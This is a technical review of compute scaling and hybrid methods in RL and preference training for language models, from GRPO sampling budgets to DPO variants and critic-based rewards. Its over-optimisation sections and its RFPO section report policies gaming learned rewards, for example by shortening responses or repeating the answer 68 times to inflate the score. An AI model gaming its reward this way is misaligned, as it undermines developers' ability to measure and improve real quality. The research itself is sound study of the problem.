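Khatri and colleagues looked for design choices that raise the ceiling rather than only help the policy reach it sooner. They first changed one choice at a time in a basic recipe similar to GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Two changes raised the ceiling considerably. One was computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The other was replacing DAPO's clipped loss with CISPO, which uses the plain REINFORCE update and caps the weight that a probability ratio can give to a token. Different ways of normalising the advantages made little difference.

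They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed the choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time nearly every version had about the same ceiling, including those without CISPO or the higher precision. The versions differed mainly in speed. For example, the exponent $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss.

The two rounds gave different results about which choices raise the ceiling, probably because each choice's effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Higher precision corrects small numerical errors that can destabilise training with DAPO's loss but do less harm with CISPO. The first round's ceilings are also less certain, because they are extrapolated from shorter runs and the basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

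Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model raised the ceiling more consistently than smaller changes did. Allowing about 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 gave a ceiling of 0.645, but training needed more than four times as much computation to reach the midpoint of its gains. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning computation.

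Asynchronous training mainly affected speed. The best version sent new weights to the generator as soon as they were ready, even in the middle of a response, and let training run up to eight steps ahead of the generator. It reached a similar or slightly higher ceiling much sooner than alternating between generation and updates. Yan and colleagues had found that PPO ended up worse with responses five steps old, so how old responses can be before they harm training seems to depend on the rest of the system.

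### How many responses to sample per prompt

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to use it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget as the total number of generated responses, which is the number of problems per batch times the number of responses per problem times the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of a million responses allows about 4,000 updates with 8 responses per problem, or about 60 updates with 512.

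One study trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The best number of responses per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. Models trained with small groups of responses improved quickly at first but stopped early, while those trained with large groups kept improving for longer. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512, and larger groups gave no further gain.

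The best number of attempts per problem levelled off sooner on harder problems, which the model had solved at most once in 16 tries. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups of attempts use much of the budget on problems the policy can't yet solve. With smaller groups, the policy gets more updates and learns more from problems it sometimes solves.

Theory for a single problem favours more updates over more responses, but the experiments favoured more responses. The proposed explanation is interference between problems. In runs with equal computation, training with 8 responses per problem left some problems almost unsolved, even ones that the starting model had often solved. Progress was more even with 128 responses.

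The best number of responses per prompt also depends on the starting model and on how many training problems are available. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of responses had almost no effect, but they tested only 8 to 32 per prompt and kept the total batch size fixed.

### Diminishing returns with a learned reward model

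Both studies used tasks with automatically checked answers, so their results may not apply to training on human preferences. Unlike an automatic checker, a learned reward model may become less accurate as training continues.

Hou, Du and colleagues found much weaker returns in an older study that used learned reward models, *Does RLHF Scale?* (December 2024). They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with 1 to 16 responses per prompt, and most of the improvement came from the increase from 1 response to 4. The table shows average scores on five tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, on which the starting model scored 50.7.

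| Reward model | Algorithm | 4 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | PPO | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | GRPO | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | PPO | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | GRPO | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 16 added about one point with the small reward model and at most 0.3 with the large one. Switching to the large reward model improved the score and took less computation than adding responses. By the operation count used earlier, and with a critic as large as the policy, PPO takes about 100PT per prompt with 4 responses and the large reward model, and 320PT with 16 responses and the small one. The 16-response setup scored half a point lower, though a difference that small could be chance.

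But on AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers, the smaller reward model produced better policies, and scores fell when the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt. They suggest the larger reward model may have overfitted to noise in the preference data.

Larger policies also gained less from training. With the reward model fixed at 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with Llama 4 Scout's higher ceiling, which refers to the final score rather than the gain. A strong policy has less room to improve and may also need a better reward model than a weak one does.

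During training, the reward kept rising while scores on most of the reasoning tests levelled off. Hou and colleagues think errors in the reward model may be the cause.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

True quality can also fall while the reward model's score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring it with human judges would take very many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model chose the better response in each pair, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against a smaller model and tracked the gold model's score as a stand-in for true quality.

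They used two kinds of optimisation. PPO trains the policy in the usual way. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

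The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. In both formulas, the first term is the gain from following the reward model, and the second is the growing loss from its errors.

With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for PPO, the gain in gold score is 0.58 at a KL divergence of 10, peaks at 0.74 near 55, and falls to 0.50 at 200. At about 400, the policy is no better than when it started.

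In PPO runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ was roughly proportional to the number of steps. Under the PPO formula, training for twice as many steps as it takes to reach the peak therefore loses 39% of the gain, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The saturating curve from mathematics never falls, so it can't describe this loss.

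Gao and colleagues tested what raises or delays the peak in gold score. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons was much better.

Adding a KL penalty did not raise the policy's gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. A larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's, but the larger policy gained less, as Hou and colleagues also found later.

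DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. The formula used for PPO fitted these win rates well.

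When the constraint was loose, the policy was best after only about a quarter of a single pass through the data, and training on the rest made it worse. The largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all, while the smallest models declined almost immediately.

The decline is hard to see from the training statistics. For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. To detect the decline, a developer has to generate answers from several saved versions of the policy and have a trusted judge compare them. A fair comparison of two methods at a large budget should also use the best saved version from each run, because performance may have dropped well below its peak by the last one.

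### How labels limit useful computation

The number of human comparisons affects how far a developer can usefully optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy and $M$ is the number of comparisons. This is a simplified form that leaves out how much comparisons for one prompt help with another. The argument treats the quality of responses as random draws from a normal distribution. Comparisons can identify good responses only among those they cover, and the best of $m$ draws improves very slowly as $m$ grows, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m}$.

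More optimisation helps while the divergence $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. To double the useful divergence, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons.

To test the role of $M$, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest reward model, a formula with the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and one with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. A formula proportional to $M$ explained only 57%. The fits were slightly worse with noisy labels.

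These tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human labels to future work. The useful divergence may also differ for PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

If the limit holds for trained policies, a small set of preference labels can prevent a method that needs more compute from ever overtaking one that needs less. In the made-up example, the compute-heavy method leads only after 11,000 GPU-hours, but the labels might support only 5,000 GPU-hours of useful training. The theory applies when developers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about the pairs' quality. It doesn't cover developers who collect new judgements on the policy's latest responses, as they do when retraining the reward model between rounds.

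## Can a ranking loss be given step-level detail without sampling?

Step-level feedback usually takes extra computation. DPO takes little, but it applies the same coefficient to every token of a response. Several hybrids keep DPO's fixed dataset and try to identify which tokens or steps made a response better or worse. Most build on a score that a DPO policy already gives each token.

### A reward for every token

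DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference model, and that log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each term of the sum as the reward for one token:

$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, they show what this term measures:

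$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's own reward and $V_t$ is the value of the text before it, meaning the reward the best policy can still expect, net of the KL penalty. If only the finished response earns a reward, $r_t$ is zero until the last token. Every earlier token's score is then the change in value it produces, much like the change in a critic's estimate in PPO. A perfectly trained DPO policy would therefore contain a critic without extra computation.

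An example shows how this could locate an error. Suppose people prefer "Insulin lowers blood sugar" to "Insulin raises blood sugar", and each word is one token. The table gives the rejected sentence's probabilities under the reference model and under two policies that DPO could produce, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Token | Reference | Policy A | Reward under A | Policy B | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
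| Insulin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| raises | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.23 | 0.30 | 0 |
| blood | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| sugar | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Whole sentence | 0.108 | 0.0108 | −0.23 | 0.0108 | −0.23 |

Policy A has learned which word is wrong. Policy B writes "Insulin raises" as often as before but then avoids "blood", so it might write "Insulin raises glucose". If both policies give the preferred sentence the same probability, their DPO losses are identical, so the label gives no reason to choose A.

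More comparisons would help identify the rewards. A pair in which "Insulin raises glucose" loses would count against policy B, and data covering every possible response would leave only one set of token rewards. Real datasets cover very few of the possible responses, so the learned rewards depend on how the network generalises.

In this example it would probably generalise well. The words "blood sugar" appear in both sentences, so training raises their probability in one and lowers it in the other, and the two updates largely offset each other. Most of the change then falls on the word that differs. But two responses that a model wrote independently may differ in almost every sentence, so their updates would offset each other very little.

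The network's output layer also biases updates toward uncertain tokens. An update changes a token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, so "raises" initially gets a weight of 0.7 and "sugar" a weight of 0.1. Here the uncertain word happens to be the wrong one, but a harmless choice between two synonyms would also get a large weight.

### Do the token rewards find errors?

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards differed at both changes and were about the same elsewhere. The researchers call this evidence qualitative, and it's an easy case because the two summaries were otherwise identical.

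They also used the rewards to guide generation with beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends those with the highest total probability. Keeping five raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation. The rewards are therefore useful as a search score, but that only requires their total to be right, not each individual reward.

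Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token rewards during a DPO run. The tokens with the largest rewards early in training often did not have the largest rewards at the end. Rewards also fluctuated more where the reference model was uncertain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86), as expected from the output layer's bias. The paper also cites work by Chen et al. in which implicit rewards gave too much weight to punctuation and line breaks.

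Zhao and colleagues argue that this noise occurs early in training and settles later. As evidence, they compare each saved version of the model with the last one, so agreement has to reach 100% at the end even if the final ranking is wrong. Testing accuracy would require comparing the ranking with errors that people have marked, such as the spans that Wu and colleagues collected for their fine-grained rewards, and neither paper does this.

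### Weighting the tokens

If some tokens matter more than others, the loss can give them more weight. A general form of the idea is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t c_t^w\, \hat r_t^w - \sum_t c_t^l\, \hat r_t^l\Big)$$

where $c_t$ is a token's weight and the superscripts mark the preferred and the rejected response. With every weight equal to 1, this is ordinary DPO. A weight of 2 on "raises" would double the push against that word.

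*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its weights from the token rewards of an existing model, in practice one trained with DPO, so it requires another training run first. Se-DPO computes the weights during training. A small network takes the size of a token's current reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that point, and returns a weight. The weights average 1 within each response, and they start out uniform because the rewards are all close to zero at first. DPO already runs both the trained model and the reference model on every response, so Se-DPO needs no further passes through them.

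DPO's derivation relies on a normalising constant that cancels because both responses share it. If the weights differ between positions, each position has its own constant, and these no longer cancel once the two texts diverge. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe their loss as an approximation.

The methods were tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two different reward models choosing the pairs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are percentage win rates, and those for AlpacaEval are not adjusted for length. MT-Bench figures are scores from a GPT-4 judge for answers to multi-turn questions.

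| Method | AlpacaEval, PairRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | MT-Bench, PairRM | AlpacaEval, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | MT-Bench, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 41.7 | 30.4 | 8.0 | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Fixed token weights | 42.3 | 31.2 | 8.0 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 | 34.3 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 47.2 | 42.6 | 7.4 | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

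Se-DPO's win rates were 5 to 12 points higher than DPO's, but its MT-Bench scores fell below the starting model's. This drop didn't occur in the paper's two smaller models, which were trained with LoRA. TGDPO gained about 2 points on AlpacaEval in the same paper, while Zhu and colleagues reported gains of up to 6.2 points.

Se-DPO trains its weighting network and its policy with the same loss, so the network learns whatever weights reduce that loss. A higher win rate therefore doesn't show that the weights fall on the right words.

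### Token-level DPO

The earlier method with "token-level" in its name works differently. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, leave all tokens with equal weight but compare each one with a baseline. At every position, the baseline is the average log-ratio over all the words the reference model might have written there. This average equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy at that position, so the loss for their method, TDPO, becomes

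$$-\log \sigma\big(u - \alpha\,\beta\,[D(y_l) - D(y_w)]\big)$$

where $u$ is DPO's margin and $D(y)$ adds up the divergences at every position in response $y$. The better of their two versions uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and blocks the gradient through $D(y_w)$. Training then limits how far the policy's predictions drift along the rejected text, where Zeng and colleagues found that drift grows fastest under DPO.

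TDPO needs no extra data or passes, because both models already compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. However, DPO can store the reference model's probabilities in advance, at one number per token of the response, while TDPO would have to store one for every token in the vocabulary at each position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and 2 bytes per number, that is 256 MB for a 1,000-token response, so in practice the reference model has to run during training.

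On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with TDPO reached 67.3% accuracy against the preferred responses, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and its responses were more varied. These 2024 results show the benefit of a better constraint on the policy. They provide little evidence about credit assignment, and Zhu and colleagues point out that TDPO uses no token-level reward.

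### Adding a ranking loss to a reward model

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, combine whole-response and token-level training in a reward model. The network has two output layers on a shared body. One produces a score for the response, as in any reward model, and the other keeps predicting the next token, as in a policy. The loss adds the two objectives:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

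The data are ordinary comparisons, so the token-level part adds no information about which words were good. Liu and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, keeping the shared body from losing what it had learned about language. By the operation count used earlier, the reference model's pass adds about a third to the computation needed to train a standard reward model.

The metric is how often each model gave the better response the higher score, averaged over five datasets. For DPO, the score is the implicit reward of the whole response.

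| Base model | DPO | Standard reward model | HAF-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 68.6% | 69.5% | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.8% | 67.1% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 75.9% | 73.2% | 76.5% |

HAF-RM's lead over DPO ranges from less than one point to more than five, but on one safety dataset, DPO did better with all three base models.

The gap was much wider on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on one dataset and tested it on related topics from RewardBench, HAF-RM averaged 82.0%, the standard reward model 74.2% and DPO 53.5%, close to chance. If the sum of DPO's token rewards barely separates good responses from bad ones on unfamiliar data, the individual rewards are unlikely to locate errors.

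HAF-RM also trains a policy, since its second output layer can generate text. Liu and colleagues found this text to be about as good as the output of a model trained with DPO alone. HAF-RM improves the reward model. To benefit from this, a developer would still need PPO, GRPO or another method that trains a policy against the reward model's scores, and most of those methods require sampling. RTO instead feeds DPO's token rewards to PPO.

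### Scoring the structure of the reasoning

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, add information that isn't in the preference labels. Their system breaks each response into a small graph, typically of three to six claims, with links showing which claims support which. It lowers the structure score for circular arguments, unsupported claims and contradictions. A verifier checks the individual claims, and the system extracts the graph three times to see how much it changes. The loss for a pair is

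$$-\,w \log \sigma\big(u + \gamma\,\Delta r\big)$$

where $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's lead in a combined score for structure and factual quality, and $w$ is smaller for pairs with unstable graphs or doubtful claims.

TUR-DPO uses step-level information without assigning credit to individual steps. Its graph describes individual claims, but the loss receives only two numbers per pair. A contradiction in the third sentence, for example, changes how strongly the whole pair counts, and every token of the response still gets the same coefficient.

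The formula also seems to work against its stated purpose. In DPO, a pair's influence shrinks as its margin grows, and a positive $\Delta r$ enlarges the margin. At the start of training with $\gamma = 1$, a pair has a weight of 0.50 if the two responses have equal structure scores. The weight falls to 0.27 if the preferred response scores one point higher and rises to 0.73 if it scores one point lower. As printed, the loss therefore gives more weight to pairs whose preferred response has the worse score. Subtracting the term would reward good structure, as intended. But the paper reports that removing the structure score lowered GSM8K accuracy from 62.8% to 59.6%, so the implementation may differ from the formula.

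TUR-DPO beat DPO by 2.6 to 4.1 points on four automatic tests of reasoning and question answering. When people evaluated answers to 200 open-ended questions, the difference was only 0.7 points. In human judgements of dialogue, TUR-DPO won 67.2% of comparisons, while DPO won 64.7% and PPO won 67.9%. With 200 items, these differences could be due to chance.

The compute figures need even more caution. Abas and colleagues report that TUR-DPO needed 42 GPU-hours to reach a 65% win rate on dialogue, compared with 48 for DPO and 67 for PPO. The same paragraph gives TUR-DPO an overhead of about 15% relative to DPO. Both could be true if TUR-DPO needed much less training, but the paper reports that it reached the target on 3.1 billion tokens instead of 3.6 billion. With a 15% overhead per token, that reduction would bring TUR-DPO to about 48 GPU-hours, the same as DPO, rather than 42.

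The carbon estimates are inconsistent too. The paper's formula gives the reported 8.7 kg of CO₂ equivalent for 42 GPU-hours, but it gives 10.0 kg for DPO and 13.9 kg for PPO, rather than the reported 20.0 and 28.0 kg. The hours are also too low for the stated number of tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on 3.1 billion tokens would take more than 150 GPU-hours on A100s running at their peak speed. The reported figures might be elapsed hours on all eight GPUs rather than GPU-hours. Until another group repeats the experiment, they are weak evidence that TUR-DPO uses less compute than DPO.

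### Comparing the next step

Step-DPO changes the labels themselves. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, make the single reasoning step the unit of comparison. Each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect next step $s_k$ after the same correct beginning $s_{<k}$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

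In the baker's problem, the shared beginning is the correct setup, "The number of rolls is 4 × 12". The preferred next step is "4 × 12 = 48" and the rejected one is "4 × 12 = 42". The opening "4 × 12 =" cancels, so the loss acts only on the two numbers. The correct arithmetic after the mistake isn't penalized because it isn't part of the loss. A developer can run this with ordinary DPO code by adding the shared steps to the prompt.

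*GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. It proves that if both continuations come from the reference model and the labels follow their advantages, step-by-step DPO has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. The labels then assign credit to individual steps, so the policy doesn't have to learn this from whole responses. In the paper's experiments, a DPO variant that concentrates on critical steps scored 1 to 7 points higher than plain DPO on all seven measures.

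Lai and colleagues report that Step-DPO, using 10,000 preference pairs and fewer than 500 training steps, raised accuracy on MATH by almost 3 percentage points for models with more than 70 billion parameters. They compared these results with the same models without Step-DPO, so the gain doesn't measure the advantage over plain DPO.

Step-DPO still needs someone or something to find the mistakes. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) criticise it for relying on people or GPT-4 to do this, and for ignoring every step except the first wrong one. Their method trains a process reward model and uses its scores for all the steps. Other developers find step pairs by tree search, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used Step-DPO for comparison, with labels from a process reward model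 that judged each step by at least eight sampled completions.

This checking can take more computation than the training. In a ten-step solution of 1,000 tokens, for example, the first mistake might be in step five. Sampling eight completions after each of the first five steps would take 56PT, in the units of the earlier worked example. Training once on the resulting pair would take 8PT, half as much as training on a DPO pair of full-length responses, because each sequence ends after 500 tokens. The 56PT doesn't include searching for a correct replacement step or checking solutions that turn out to have no mistake.

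Step-DPO's total compute can still be modest because it uses few pairs. At 64PT each, 10,000 pairs would take 640,000PT. The GRPO run by Jin and colleagues, with 460,000 responses, would take about 3.7 million PT if its responses were also 1,000 tokens long. For mathematics, developers can therefore get real step-level detail with much less compute than a long reinforcement learning run, although nobody has shown here that the two produce equally good policies.

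Lai and colleagues also found that steps the model generated itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, which they attribute to the outside text being unlike the model's own. A new model therefore benefits from new pairs, as does the same model once training has changed its mistakes. Unless developers repeat the sampling and checking, Step-DPO misses the gains that fresh samples brought to ordinary DPO.

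Step pairs are hardest to make for tasks without a checkable answer, where preference training is most needed. When a solution to a math problem with a known answer is wrong, sampling completions from its intermediate steps can locate the first wrong step. But a tactless letter may have no single sentence that makes it tactless, and sampling more endings won't identify one unless a person or a reward model judges each ending.

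## Can reinforcement learning be made cheaper with rankings, offline data or staged training?

Methods that add detail to DPO without sampling give up the gains from fresh responses. Other hybrids keep the sampling and try to make it more productive by changing the reward, reusing a model from earlier training, adding existing data to the loss, or starting with a stage that needs less computation. Most of these reduce the work done in the training loop, but shift part of it to a judge, an earlier training run or a dataset.

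### Win counts as rewards

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses, often writes out its reasoning, and picks the better one. *RRC* trained a generative and an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons. The generative model ranked responses much more accurately, but the policies trained with it were only slightly better.

The paper attributes the problem to how developers convert the judge's preference into a score. GRPO needs a number for each response, so developers typically use the judge's probability of preferring that response to one produced by greedy decoding. Once the judge has written its reasoning, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better response can earn almost the same reward as a far better one. In a related test with a model that graded single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

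In Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), the policy generates eight responses to a prompt, a judge compares all 28 pairs, and each response earns 0.1 per win. The judge can also vote several times on each pair. If the verdicts form a cycle, the algorithm accepts the clearest ones first and ignores any that conflict with them. For example, if A beats B by eight votes to none, B beats C by six to two, and C beats A by five to three, the algorithm ranks them A, B, C and ignores C's win over A.

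Counting wins within the group doesn't measure how much better one response is than another, although the paper presents it as sensitive to margins. If the verdicts are consistent, the counts for eight responses always run from 7 to 0. After GRPO's normalisation, the best response gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst gets −1.53, even if the eight are almost identical. In that case, training amplifies whatever noise determined their order.

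A variant compares each response with a fixed set of anchors, which a reference policy writes before training. Two responses can then tie, and a large gap in quality can show up as a large gap in wins. For example, four responses might score as follows:

| Response | Wins within the group | Advantage | Anchors beaten, out of 8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.34 | 7 | +0.96 |
| B | 2 | +0.45 | 7 | +0.96 |
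| C | 1 | −0.45 | 3 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.35 |

Because the anchors never change, they stop being informative if the policy learns to beat all of them. Every response then gets the same reward and an advantage of zero.

### What the rankings cost

The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models. The number of verdicts is calculated from eight responses and eight anchors.

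| Reward | Verdicts per prompt | Training time (hours) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | – | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Judge's probability | 8 | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 | 41.3 |

Using anchors raised the win rate by 3.6 points compared with using the judge's probability, in almost the same time. That time seems to include about an hour on 16 GPUs to generate the anchors, which later runs on the same prompts could reuse. DPO scored only 29.8%, but it was trained on the reward model's preference data, and those preference pairs didn't come from the policy.

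Much of the judge's work does not show up in the training times. With eight responses per prompt, comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64 verdicts, more than twice the 28 needed to compare every pair, although *RRC* describes anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons. Eight anchors require fewer verdicts only when there are at least 18 responses per prompt. In the units of the earlier worked example, reading two responses takes 4PT. GRPO with eight responses would therefore need about 114PT per prompt with the judge's probability, 192PT with all pairs and 336PT with anchors. These figures exclude the judge's written reasoning.

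The anchor runs probably finished sooner because the system ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped their work with the policy's updates. The judge can also compare a response with the anchors as soon as that response is finished, whereas a comparison within the group has to wait for both responses. The paper reports hours but not GPU-hours or operations, so its table shows only that anchors save time for developers with enough hardware to run the judge.

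A separate comparison gave the methods equal numbers of judge queries, using 3-billion-parameter judges:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, majority vote | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Probability, averaged | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

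When the number of judge queries was roughly matched, ranking still led by 3 to 5 points on the two chat tests, so extra queries alone don't explain its advantage. On mathematics it led by about a point or less. At the paper's standard settings, one ranking method needs 28 verdicts per prompt and the other needs 64, so the match can't be exact for both. The comparison also doesn't equalize total computation.

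Using a smaller judge may be a better way to save resources. Counting wins with the 3-billion-parameter judge gave 36.4% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the 35.8% from the larger judge's probabilities. Processing 28 pairs with the small judge takes about 42PT, compared with 32PT for eight pairs with the large one, so the two setups use similar amounts of compute, but the small judge needs less memory.

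### Rewards from a DPO model

RTO, introduced in the 2024 paper *DPO Meets PPO*, runs PPO with the token rewards implied by a policy trained with DPO. If the DPO policy were optimal, PPO would have the same objective as with a single reward at the end of the response, but would learn earlier which tokens mattered.

This adds little to a PPO run by operation count. The reference model already processes every response, so the only extra step is a pass through the frozen DPO policy, which raises PPO's compute from 20PT to about 22PT per response. Training the DPO policy first takes 16PT per pair. The larger risk is that PPO would also train on any errors in the token rewards.

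### Rewards from a critic

PPO also trains a critic, which developers normally discard when a run ends. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the trained critic as the reward in a method called Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO).

On math problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the chance that the answer is correct. RFPO freezes a trained critic and uses this estimate as the reward in place of the answer checker. The critic's earlier predictions still provide the baseline, so a token's advantage is the new reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. "Reward-free" describes only the second phase of training, since the critic had already learned from about 563,000 responses that a program had marked.

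The raw estimate is a poor reward because it falls as responses get longer, even when they are equally correct. In an early run, the policy therefore learned to shorten its responses, cutting their length by 73% within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Li and colleagues subtract a correction for length, then apply a threshold to make the reward 1 or 0. They fit the correction and the threshold on 512 marked responses, where the corrected reward agreed with the checker 93.4% of the time.

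The threshold matters as much as the correction. Without it, one policy's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, above ordinary PPO's peak of 25.0%, but ended at 16.2%. The policy had begun to repeat itself, stating its answer 68 times per response, up from about two. With the threshold, the policy gains no extra reward for raising the estimate once an answer has passed, and training stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

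The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter policy on eight A100 GPUs. Freezing the critic removed its 151-second update and cut the median step from 582 to 421 seconds, so 300 steps took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. Averaged over four tests, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 41.1% with RFPO and to 41.8% with PPO, which is a gain of 0.39 and 0.46 points per 100 GPU-hours, respectively. Each score comes from one checkpoint and the gains are small, so the comparison can't show that the two rewards are equally good.

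### How many runs repay the critic?

Training the critic took 901 GPU-hours. Each later run saves 107, so a developer who trained the critic only for this purpose would need nine runs to recover the cost:

$$\frac{901}{388 - 281} \approx 8.4$$

Including the 38 GPU-hours spent on validation raises the result to 8.8, which is still nine runs.

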